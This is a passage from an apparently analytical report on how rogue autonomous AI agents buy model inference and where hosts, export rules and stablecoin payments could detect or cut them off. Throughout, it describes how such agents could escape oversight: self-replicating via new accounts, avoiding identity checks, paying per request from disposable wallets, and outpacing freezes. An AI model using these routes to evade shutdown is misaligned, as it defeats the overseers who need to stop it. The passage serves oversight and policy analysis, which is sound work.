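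Stored prompts can also leak. Venice argues that companies share user data with advertisers and governments, that breaches often go unreported, and that the only reasonable protection is to avoid collecting the data. Venice sells privacy, so it has an interest in this argument, but the prompt thefts that Dragos found in 2026 support it. Agents' prompts are especially likely to contain passwords and keys. A host that logged everything to catch rogue agents would also collect keys that a rogue agent could use if it got into the logs.

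A host that can't read its customers' prompts has to wait for somebody to complain. If an agent attacks a company's server, the company will probably complain to someone. But if an agent spends months quietly earning money and paying for more copies of itself, there may be no victim who notices, and the host has little chance of discovering what the agent is doing. By the time a complaint arrives, there may be many more copies.

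The stronger argument for keeping logs is therefore that they help a host detect problems early. Once a host has received a credible complaint, it needs the customer's identity more than old prompts, because it has to find the right account and keep the same customer from opening another. Keeping only flagged prompts, as Google does, preserves some evidence and intrudes less on privacy, but it depends on a classifier that can recognise the problem.

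OpenRouter gives a 1% discount to customers who choose to let it log their prompts, according to Char, a software company. If an agent's owner accepted the discount and then forgot about the agent, OpenRouter might have a complete record of the agent's work.

### What metadata can show about an agent

Even without the text of an account's prompts, a host can see how much the account uses, when, and how it pays. An agent's usage tends to follow a recognisable pattern. The number of prompt tokens grows with each step as the history gets longer, and falls when the program starts a new task or shortens the history. Requests may arrive all night, each a few seconds after the previous answer. But a company's supervised coding agent produces the same pattern, so it can help a host find agents but not tell which of them have no responsible operator.

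Account records may reveal more about whether anyone is supervising an agent. Venice may log browser information and product events, which could show whether anybody still visits the account's pages. If nobody has logged in for months while an automatic payment keeps adding credit, the owner may have forgotten the agent. But many reliable business programs show the same pattern, so the host's best next step would be to write to the owner, which a service without accounts can't do.

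Checks for rare problems also produce many false alarms. Suppose a host has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to agents without a responsible operator. A metadata check that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 of the agents' accounts and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to such agents. A host that stores prompts could have staff read a sample from each flagged account. With ZDR, staff would have to contact thousands of customers or, if the contract allows it, watch their new requests.

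A complaint can narrow the search considerably. An agent's program often acts as soon as it receives an answer, so an action on the victim's server should come shortly after the host finishes a completion. Suppose the victim recorded six actions, and for each one an ordinary account has a 10% chance of having received a completion in the preceding two seconds. If the six matches are independent, the chance that a particular innocent account matches all of them is:

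0.1⁶ = 1 in 1,000,000

A host with a million accounts would then expect about one false match. In practice there would be more, since accounts that run constantly would match nearly every time, and an agent's tools may take minutes to finish. Still, the host could narrow a million accounts to a short list using only timestamps. If the agent bought through a router, the router would have to do the matching.

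There is little evidence that hosts can detect autonomous agents in practice from metadata alone. Two of the signs Anthropic used in its distillation case, shared payment methods and synchronized requests, don't require stored prompts. But Anthropic could also examine the requests themselves, and it didn't publish how many accounts it missed or wrongly suspected. The specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed disagreed about technical traces, and the OpenRouter study wasn't designed to find unsupervised agents. None of these sources measures how often a metadata check would catch an autonomous agent, or how many legitimate programs it would flag.

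## Whether know-your-customer law reaches buyers of inference

Hosts that ask new customers for only an email address have usually chosen to do so, and an agent refused elsewhere can look for one of them. A law requiring every seller to identify its customers would leave the agent fewer places to look. The United States came close to such a law for cloud computing in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks for companies that rent out computers. But the proposal applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and buying tokens probably doesn't count as buying IaaS.

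### The proposed rule of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, wrote *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. The bureau was carrying out two presidential orders. A January 2021 order from the first Trump administration called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and an October 2023 order from the Biden administration added duties for foreign resellers and reports on the training of large AI models.

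Every American provider would have needed a customer identification program. At a minimum, the provider would have collected every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the network addresses from which the customer used or managed the account. It would have done this partly to work out which customers were foreign, and would have had to verify only the foreign ones. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it.

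The bureau would have let providers choose how to verify customers, using documents or other evidence, as long as they reached a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Each provider would have needed a policy for customers it couldn't verify, including when to refuse them and when to close their accounts. It would have had to keep its records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

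An American provider could have sold through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a program that met the same standard. If evidence showed that a reseller had no working program, or suggested malicious activity, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. It would also have had to report any malicious activity and close the accounts behind it.

The reporting requirement for AI training would have been narrower. A provider would have had to tell the department when a foreign customer used its machines to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks, with the technical thresholds to follow. The proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Running a finished model doesn't fit that definition, so an agent that only bought inference would never have triggered a report, however much it bought.

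The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce, after an investigation, forbid American providers to open or keep accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country with a serious record of abuse. Many companies would then have received the same instruction at once, unlike the independent hosts in the simple model. But the order would have taken effect 30 days after publication, leaving time to open many new accounts. It would also have applied to persons, meaning individuals and entities, so the government would first have had to identify who was behind an agent's accounts.

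### Four buyers

To meet the definition of IaaS, a product has to provide processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, and the customer has to be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined." Free trials count, and so do managed services, in which the provider looks after part of the system, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* also notes. The proposal adds that the customer typically controls the operating system, the storage and any applications.

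The table applies this definition to four ways of using an open-weight model.

| Purchase | What the customer chooses | Would the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a shared endpoint | The prompt and a few settings | Probably not |
| A dedicated endpoint for the customer's own fine-tuned model | The weights | Unclear |
| A rented GPU machine | All the software | Yes |
| Tokens through a router | The prompt, a few settings and perhaps the host | Probably not |

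A host that sells tokens from a shared endpoint chooses the model and the program that runs it. The customer sends text and gets text back. A prompt affects what the model writes, but it isn't software the customer has installed. The answer could be different if the account came with a sandbox for running the customer's own code, since the host would then be renting out computing power as well as the model.

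The hardest case is the dedicated endpoint, where a customer adapts an open model with its own training data and the host reserves GPUs for the result. One could argue that the weights are only data, which the host's program reads much as a photo site's program displays pictures its users upload. But the customer has put something on the machine that the host didn't choose, and the definition expressly includes managed services and machines reserved for one customer. If the host also lets the customer upload a program to run the model, the service looks like ordinary IaaS.

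A router's customers, like a host's, receive only tokens and can't install software. The bureau proposed to treat American resellers of IaaS as providers that must run their own identity checks. That would cover a router that resells tokens only if tokens count as IaaS.

### The case for covering routers

One argument that the proposal covers routers and other AI gateways comes from its preamble, where the bureau explains the definition. It says IaaS includes every service in which the customer pays a third party for access to underlying hardware that the customer doesn't control. Its examples include proxy services, content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors) and services that look up the addresses of domain names. A router works as a proxy, and a customer who buys tokens doesn't control the GPUs.

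Taken literally, though, this explanation would cover web email, online games and nearly everything else that people use over the internet. The words about software that isn't predefined would then have no effect. Those words come from the 2021 order that the bureau was supposed to implement, and a preamble is weak authority for ignoring them. Companies had earlier asked the bureau to leave out cloud services that offer finished software. The bureau replied only that it had considered all the comments, and it would probably have said more if it meant to regulate the whole software industry.

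The text therefore suggests that token sellers are excluded, but the examples show that the bureau wanted a wide definition. It asked for comments on which products should count, so a final rule could have covered token sellers or excluded them.

### What the checks would have found

Even on the narrow reading, many agents would have had to pass an identity check somewhere. An agent's program often runs on a rented server, and the proposal lists virtual private servers as an example of IaaS. If an agent broke into a company's network from such a server, the victim would have the server's network address, and an American server company would have a name, a payment source and the network addresses used to manage the account. Investigators could have started there without knowing which host sold the agent its tokens. The server company could also have shut down the agent's program.

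Hosts also often rent their GPUs, so a host would have been a customer under the proposal as well as a seller. Its cloud provider would have collected the host's details and, if the host was foreign, verified them, so the government would have known who ran the host. It would not have known who used the host, because the host would not have had to check the people who bought tokens from it. The duties of a foreign reseller applied only to those who resold IaaS.

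The checks had weaknesses even where they applied. A provider didn't have to verify a customer who appeared to be American, so someone posing convincingly as an American might have avoided verification. An agent using its owner's genuine account would have passed every check, although the provider would have known whom to contact. Some companies told the bureau that the scheme would fail because malicious users are skilled at avoiding identity checks.

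Identity checks could still slow a population of agents by making each new account more expensive. In the earlier model, each working account earns enough to buy *g* new ones a day. The population shrinks if *g* is below the rate at which hosts close accounts. Suppose an account earns $40 a day and a new one costs $20, so *g* is 2. If checks raised the cost to $100, *g* would fall to 0.4, and the population would shrink if hosts closed half of the accounts each day. Without the checks, the agents would buy new accounts four times as fast as hosts closed old ones. These figures are invented, and the effect would disappear if even one large host were exempt.

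### The privacy objection

A rule about foreign customers would have required providers to collect data from Americans too, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them who they are. Providers would have had to keep that data for years after people stopped using the service. The privacy objection would be stronger for inference, because a host that stores prompts could link them to a verified name.

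To limit the harm to privacy, the bureau's proposal would have required providers to store the records securely and show them only to employees and outsiders who needed them. The bureau also asked whether privacy-preserving technology could verify the same information, and it believed the proposal was compatible with European and Californian privacy law. But a securely stored identity record can still leak, and a journalist in a repressive country may not want one to exist.

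A host may not need to hold identity data itself to find rogue agents. A separate company could verify each customer and give the host a code that stayed the same whenever that customer opened an account. The host could refuse accounts with that code, and a court could order the verifying company to reveal the customer's name. The proposal's flexible approach to verification might have allowed this, though its minimum list of data would have had to change.

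### What became of the proposal

The proposal appears never to have become a binding rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated record of federal rules, showed no final version in February 2026. This is weak evidence because the tracker hadn't retrieved the proposal's text. But the bureau also lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order. The duties for foreign resellers and the reports on AI training both depended on that order.

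The identity checks on foreign customers were based on the 2021 order, which relies on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The government extended that emergency in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), so the department could try to finish that part of the rule. Until it finishes, the proposal doesn't require a host, a router or even a company that rents out GPU machines to identify anyone. Sanctions law forbids American companies to serve certain people, which gives hosts a reason to check names, but it doesn't require an identity check for every new account.

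### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that did take effect has a different purpose, which is to stop Chinese companies from renting time in other countries on the advanced AI chips that American export controls had stopped them from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still taking comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

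Its main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance." Those customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The list has 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026).

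Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can calculate. For each chip, it is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The aggregate is the sum over all the chips, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

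That would fill 95 servers with eight GPUs each. Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would also exceed the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low, because an abandoned rule from January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. But the threshold is still far more than one agent needs, since 47 copies of a model that runs on 16 H100s could operate without passing 12 million.

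The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center starts selling more computing to Chinese companies than the threshold allows, the bureau treats this as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if nobody moves a machine. Splitting the work among several sites doesn't avoid the threshold if they operate as one system. A chip seller has to find out how the data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center can't or won't explain, the bureau presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

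Data centers that already provided significant computing to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Applying by then isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats the 12 million threshold as the relevant level.

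The bureau also claims that some of these arrangements were illegal all along. It now interprets a 2023 control as covering chips in a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing. Companies that understood the control differently are supposed to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past arrangements contestable.

### How the rule could reach a host's customers

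The November rule comes closest to addressing inference when a customer has customers of its own. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble on a data center whose customer is itself permitted but is "providing SI models to a D:5 company." SI stands for super intelligence, the government's new term for AI, and D:5 is the list of embargoed countries.

Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents GPUs to a Canadian host, and the host sells tokens to a company in Shanghai. Neither the data center nor the host is Chinese, but the host is arguably providing a model to a Chinese company, so the data center has to know about the sale to count it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that data centers may need to change their contracts to get this information, and that their customers may have to change the terms they offer to others. A router between the host and the Shanghai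 company would make the chain longer, and the host might then know the company only as a hashed code.

It isn't clear how to count shared GPUs. Suppose a host has 1,600 H100s in Malaysia, totaling about 25.3 million TPP, and sells 30% of its tokens to Chinese companies. If only their share counts, they have access to about 7.6 million TPP and the host is under the threshold. If their requests can run on any of the GPUs, they arguably have access to all 25.3 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that companies will have to devise their own way to measure this, and that the rule doesn't make clear whether the access of separate Chinese customers is added together.

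A cautious host might avoid the calculation and ask every business customer to name its owners. Another might stop serving Chinese companies from its foreign data centers. The rule exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, but the exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so it wouldn't help a seller of language models.

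Licences to export chips to China can also require a host to check its customers' identities. Under a January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to export certain chips to China case by case. The Chinese buyer must vet its customers and users, including those with only remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A cloud company in Beijing that imported such chips could therefore have a stricter duty to know its customers than a host in California. But it would be looking for banned companies and foreign military users, and an agent might be neither.

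### Why the rule would rarely affect an agent

The November rule doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. So it doesn't cover an agent that buys tokens from a host whose GPUs are in the United States, even if a Chinese company owns the account. Many of the best-known hosts could probably serve all their customers from American data centers.

A data center could comply fully with the rule and still serve thousands of rogue agents, because outside the United States the checks concern who owns a company. An agent that no longer answers to an operator has no headquarters or parent company of its own. Its tokens don't count towards the threshold if it uses a Brazilian designer's account, even if it belongs to a population of agents that fills a thousand GPUs. If it uses a Shanghai company's account, its tokens count with everything else the company buys,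 but nobody has to check whether a person is supervising it.

The rule might help indirectly, because a host that collects ownership documents from business customers would find it easier to contact the owner of a misbehaving agent and harder to claim that it couldn't know who the customer was. But the rule isn't about individuals with a credit card and a small account, and an agent would be more likely to pose as one of them than as a company with a parent in Macau.

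### The Remote Access Security Act

The bureau may not have had the power to make this rule. It had earlier advised that selling computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls, because the provider doesn't send the customer any chips, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. A company challenging the rule could argue that the bureau wouldn't have needed the bill if it already had that authority.

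The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale published its analysis. Unless the Senate acts first or somebody adds it to another bill, it would lapse when this Congress ends and have to start again in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a bipartisan push for stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill. It also reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate Nvidia and the chip trade.

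The act would strengthen the bureau's legal authority, but it wouldn't by itself require hosts to identify their customers. It is meant to keep foreign adversaries from using American technology through the cloud. The bureau could use it to require broader identity checks, but would probably still aim them at Chinese companies rather than agents.

### European and state law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes its duties for general-purpose models mainly on the companies that develop them and put them on the market. Those companies must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the requirements are lighter for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. A host that runs somebody else's unmodified weights may not count as the model's provider, and none of these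 duties requires anyone to verify who is buying tokens.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, also regulates developers. It requires the largest ones to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but doesn't require hosts to check customers. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who bought enough computing to train a very large model. It wouldn't have covered an agent, which needs only enough computing to run a model that somebody else has trained.

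Lau and colleagues think that states may now move faster than Congress, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November 2026. The AI-related campaign promises they mention concern data centers and digital surveillance. A state government worried about surveillance might be reluctant to make every host keep records on its customers.

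## Paying for inference with cryptocurrency

Even where the law doesn't require a host to identify its customers, their payments may reveal who they are. People who pay by card have usually shown identification to a bank, and the bank or the payment processor can decline the charge. A cryptocurrency wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys that anyone, including a program, can create without permission. If a host accepts payment from one, an agent could buy inference without anyone checking its identity. But other companies handle the payment, and some of them can block it.

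Most of these payments use a stablecoin, a crypto token pegged to a currency such as the US dollar. The usual one is USDC, which the American company Circle issues.

### Cards, prepaid balances and payments per request

OpenRouter's card customers pay through Stripe, and IlSoftware.it's *Perché Stripe compra OpenRouter* notes that OpenRouter was using Radar, Stripe's fraud-detection tool, by January 2026. Cardholders can also dispute a charge afterwards, so the owner of a stolen card can report the fraud.

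A customer who buys credits with cryptocurrency avoids the card checks but still has an account and a key that the seller can revoke. Someone who pays for each request separately may have no account or key to revoke.

| Payment | What the seller has | Who can block the payment | What the agent keeps after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | An account and the processor's record of the payer | The seller, the processor, the card's bank | Credit it has already bought |
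| Prepaid crypto balance | An account and the record of a crypto payment | The seller, the checkout company, the stablecoin's issuer | Credit it has already bought |
| Crypto for each request | A wallet address and a network address | The seller, the payment's intermediary, the stablecoin's issuer | Money in its other wallets |

Prepaid credit still works after the card used to buy it is blocked, and a single $25,000 purchase would last a very active agent 96 days. An agent that pays for each request has to pay again within seconds, so blocking its wallet would interrupt it almost immediately.

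### How x402 works

The best-known way to pay per request is x402, an open protocol that makes payment part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, launched it in May 2025. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s for a payment system that nobody built. Fixed card fees made small payments uneconomic. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, puts the minimum card fee at 30 cents, nearly six times the price of the step in the earlier example (5.2 cents).

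An agent could buy that step through x402 as follows.

1. The agent's program sends its request to the host without a key or a payment.
2. The host returns status 402 with the price and the address of its own wallet.
3. The program uses its wallet's private key to sign an authorization for 5.2 cents in USDC to that address. No money has moved yet.
4. The program repeats the request with the signed authorization attached.
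5. The host passes the authorization to a facilitator, an intermediary that verifies it and submits the transfer to a blockchain, the public ledger that records who holds the tokens.
6. The USDC moves to the host's wallet, and the host returns the model's answer.

The facilitator also pays the blockchain's transaction fee, known as gas. Crypto APIs, a company that runs a facilitator, says in its *x402 Overview* that a facilitator can't move money the payer hasn't authorized. A facilitator can therefore refuse an agent's payment but can't take the agent's savings.

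This procedure suits inference poorly because the host must set a price before it knows how many tokens the model will generate. The host can charge a fixed price per request or use a variable-price scheme called "upto", in which the buyer authorizes a maximum. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any use of "upto" among x402 sellers in a public catalogue that Coinbase operates. The 11 addresses that advertised it had earned at most about $1,041 over their lifetime. A prepaid balance handles variable prices more easily, which may be one reason hosts still prefer it.

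### Which checks remain

x402's *Seamless AI Payments, One Line of Code*, a promotional leaflet, lists the steps that the protocol removes. The customer no longer creates an account, adds a payment method subject to a know-your-customer check, buys credits or looks after an API key. Stripe's *Machine payments* makes a similar point about ordinary sign-up, which needs human input and so stops agents from finishing a task alone. For someone trying to shut an agent off, each of these steps was an opportunity to ask who was responsible for it.

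The exchange that sold the USDC may still have a record of the buyer's identity. Ling and colleagues traced the first funds of three wallets that had made millions of suspicious payments to the exchanges Binance and Gate. An investigator with legal authority could ask those exchanges who made the withdrawals. There would be no such record for an agent that earned its USDC from other wallets, although there might be one for the wallets that paid it.

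Facilitators see the payer's address, the recipient's address and the amount. Ling and colleagues identified 30 of these companies on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase controls and that carries most x402 payments. The largest handled 63.5% of payments, which alone puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, above 4,000. The index would be only 292 if each of the 129 addresses that the facilitators used to submit transactions were counted as a separate firm. If the largest facilitator refused an agent's payments, it would interrupt the agent's access to every host that relies on it, though a host could switch to another facilitator. A company needs no one's approval to become a facilitator.

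Circle has broader power because nearly all of x402's value moves in its token, USDC. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM, put the share at 99.6%. The token's software lets Circle block an address from sending or receiving USDC. A freeze therefore applies at every host that takes USDC, even one willing to serve the agent, much as closing an OpenRouter account cuts the agent off from every host behind the router. TFTC (2026), in *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows*, complains that x402 payments depend on two trusted third parties although users call them permissionless. TFTC promotes Bitcoin as the alternative, but its description of x402 is accurate.

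Card processors can also handle crypto payments. Stripe's *x402* describes a procedure in which the agent pays into a deposit address that Stripe provides, and Stripe records the payment. Stripe is buying OpenRouter, so it may have records of both card and crypto customers. Coinbase's *Payment Acceptance API* lets sellers void or refund x402 payments, so a cautious seller can review them. Hodge warns that a basic x402 payment has no pause for review, because the agent signs the transfer and the facilitator submits it without human approval.

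Some companies are adding identity checks back. World, an identity project associated with Sam Altman, has released software that attaches proof that a human is behind the agent to the agent's wallet, according to DeFiprime's *Stripe's MPP vs. x402*. A host that required this proof could hold somebody responsible without knowing their name. But an unsupervised agent using its owner's genuine proof would still pass the check, and an agent without proof could look for a host that didn't require it.

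### Hosts that take cryptocurrency

NanoGPT, described earlier, sells some requests without an account and documents x402 payments for inference. Other hosts accept cryptocurrency but still require an account. Cloudflare's *Stablecoin payments* describes a checkout where customers can pay in USDC, including for products billed by use. Cloudflare screens the paying wallet and may reject it. It advises customers whose wallets are rejected to use a different wallet or payment method, so the screening restricts the source of money more than the customer.

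Crypto news outlets have reported that OpenRouter is moving to x402, but OpenRouter's documentation doesn't mention x402. OpenRouter used to let programs buy credits with cryptocurrency through its API. According to its *Crypto API* documentation, it removed this function because Coinbase had retired the system behind it, and programs that try to use it now get an error. To pay with cryptocurrency, customers have to use a Coinbase checkout on OpenRouter's website, which is harder for software to do.

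An agent whose program can only send API requests now needs a person to top up its OpenRouter balance, though one that can operate a web browser might still be able to do so through the website. OpenRouter didn't make this change to stop agents. Quickly adopting x402 would remove the obstacle, especially if OpenRouter accepted payment without an account.

### The claimed totals

By April 2026, x402's supporters were citing about 165 million payments worth about $50 million in total, an average of about 30 cents each. GOAT Network (2026), a blockchain company, traces the payment count and the total to the launch that month of a marketplace called Agent.market.

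The same totals were still appearing in October. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) ("After 138 million on-chain payments, what are AI agents buying?") reports September figures from the analytics company Chainalysis of more than 165 million payments, worth more than $50 million, across all networks, including more than 138 million payments on Base. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million on Base by 23 June, so either the two counts use different definitions or growth nearly stopped over the summer.

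Other counts cover different periods and networks. OpenZeppelin cites a report by the trading firm Keyrock on payments by AI agents. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on research with the data company Artemis, excludes payments that look like tests or wash trading (trading with oneself to make a market look busy).

| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
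| GOAT Network | x402, to April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | 30 cents |
| OpenZeppelin | Agents' payments, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa | x402 without suspected tests and wash trading, to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

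Payment sizes are very uneven, so the averages don't describe a typical payment. FintecDaily reports that 87% of the payments on Base and other networks were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents. According to TFTC, payments above $1 carried 95% of the value on Base. Visa says the average payment is a fraction of a cent. Its own totals give a higher average, though a typical payment could be that small.

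FintecDaily also reports that inference is the largest category of purchase, at perhaps 2 cents for an answer and 8 cents for a piece of code. If that is right, agents already use x402 to pay for inference, but the category's size depends on which payments are real purchases.

### Estimates of real commerce

Payment counts are easy to inflate because facilitators pay the gas fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments on Base would cost about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would cover. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

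Circular payments between different wallets are harder to detect. The researchers traced where each wallet's money came from and whether it returned there. In one cluster, a funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets either $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.5 million payments to a single recipient, which received roughly $416,000 and returned 98% of it to the original funder, so the same money circulated many times.

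Ling and colleagues classified 21.2% of the payments on Base as fictitious and 63.8% as internal to a group of linked wallets. The other 15.0% went to recipients outside any group they could identify. Internal payments might include genuine purchases by customers of a company that manages their wallets, so the researchers give only a range for independent commerce, from $187,861 to $20.3 million over the nine months. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a service in the catalogue.

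Hodge used simpler filters, removing wallets that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million, about half of the total. He estimated that 0.6% to 7.5% of that came from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. The rest could come from ordinary scripts, which leave the same record.

Hodge's stricter test probably excludes the agents of most concern here. It counts a wallet only if it pays more than one seller or appears in a public register of agents, but an unsupervised agent might buy from one host for months without registering. TRM sells monitoring tools, so it could benefit from Hodge's conclusion that these payments need more monitoring. But his low estimate doesn't obviously help the company, since a larger agent economy would be a better market for its tools.

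Data from Artemis also suggests that much of the traffic was artificial. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that Artemis's filter marked an average of 64% of x402 transactions as gamed between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the peak day. Artemis keeps the filter's details secret so that people can't evade it, but this means outsiders can't check it. Transactions had fallen by more than 92% by February, according to Hoang (2026). The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that the remaining use is concentrated, with about 4,000 wallets accounting for roughly 90% of the adjusted spending.

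### The total beside the inference market

At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the 10 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day would cost $10 million. The total paid through x402 in its first year, including fictitious payments, would cover five days of OpenRouter's traffic at that price, or 25 days at 20 cents per million tokens. Nearly all inference customers must therefore pay in some other way.

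A large population of agents would be conspicuous if it paid this way. Ten thousand very active agents, each taking 5,000 steps a day, would make 50 million payments worth $2.6 million every day, and would match Hodge's entire count in four days. Ten such agents would make only 50,000 payments a day, which an observer could easily mistake for a test.

Every x402 payment leaves a public record of its time, amount, payer and recipient. In the earlier example, only the host or router could match a victim's records against the times of completions. If the agent pays for each step, anyone can try matching them against payment times on the ledger, and might find a wallet that Circle could freeze. Such a search would produce many false matches among bots that pay every few seconds. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) adds that an x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other USDC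 transfer of that type. This has little effect on counts of x402 payments on Base, because the facilitators on Ling and colleagues' list submitted 97% of such transfers there.

Prepaid credits hide the steps. The ledger shows a single purchase, and only the seller knows when the agent used the credit.

### Whether a freeze would come in time

Circle's ability to freeze USDC is the best reason to think that payment could be a shutdown point. A freeze would work only if it happened before the agent spent or moved the money. Somebody would first have to link the agent to the wallet, and if Circle then waited for a court order or a sanctions listing, that could take days or much longer.

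A very active agent spends about $260 a day at the earlier prices. At that rate, $50 would last less than five hours, so a freeze that took a week to impose would come after the wallet was empty. A wallet that started with $25,000 would still hold about $23,000 after a week, and a freeze would cut the agent off from nearly all its money. If the agent had already spent the $25,000 on credit with a host, the money would belong to the host and freezing the agent's wallet would have no effect.

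Creating a wallet is free, so someone whose spending wallet is frozen can easily replace it. Freezing the source of the wallets' money could work better. Ling and colleagues found that many wallets that look independent share a funder, and that one funder supplied the first money for more than half of the 227,000 paying wallets on Solana. But companies that manage wallets for their customers also fund them from one account, so Circle could cut off thousands of legitimate customers if it treated a shared funder as proof of a shared owner. The researchers expressly avoid making that assumption.

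Circle could instead threaten to freeze the payment address of a host that refuses to act. The agent's wallets may change every day, but the host needs a stable address where customers can pay. Freezing that address would end the host's USDC sales, including those to customers who had done nothing wrong. The threat might persuade the host to cooperate, though Circle would need very strong evidence and probably a court order. It wouldn't affect a host that took cards or a token that no issuer can freeze.

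Blocking payments alone is therefore unlikely to keep an agent stopped. A freeze can deprive an agent of money and prevent a particular wallet from paying any host in USDC, but the agent can continue with any money the freeze missed.

### An agent that has to earn its money

Freezes do more harm to an agent with a small profit. Suppose an agent earns $300 a day and spends $260 on inference. If freezes take 15% of its income, it keeps $255 and can no longer cover its costs. Circle could therefore make such an agent reduce its activity or run out of money without finding every wallet.

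Earning $300 a day through x402 would be difficult. According to Stellar, one of Coinbase's aims for the protocol was to close the "earn/spend loop", so that agents could sell services as well as buy them. Ling and colleagues found 811 recipients behind the more than 25,000 services in the catalogue, and 624 of those recipients had ever received a payment. Their median lifetime income was $3.96, enough to pay for 76 steps, and only 97 had earned at least $100. Two companies that generated listings from templates accounted for more than three quarters of the catalogue. Together they earned roughly $2,234, which would pay for one very active agent for less than nine days.

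Agents might earn more from other work, as in Bollinger and colleagues' scenario, where copies report software bugs for payment. They might also need less money. An agent that took 20 steps a day would spend about $1 a day, and discounts for repeated text could make each step much cheaper. Stolen cryptocurrency could keep even a wasteful agent running for a long time, but the victim would have a reason to trace the funds and ask Circle to freeze them.

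An agent with a human backer doesn't need to earn money. Anybody can send USDC to a wallet without opening an account at a host, so a backer could keep paying for an agent's inference even after every host had banned the backer. In that case, the most useful records of who is paying may be at the cryptocurrency exchange, because the backer probably showed identification there to buy the USDC with ordinary money.

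## Decentralized networks that serve models

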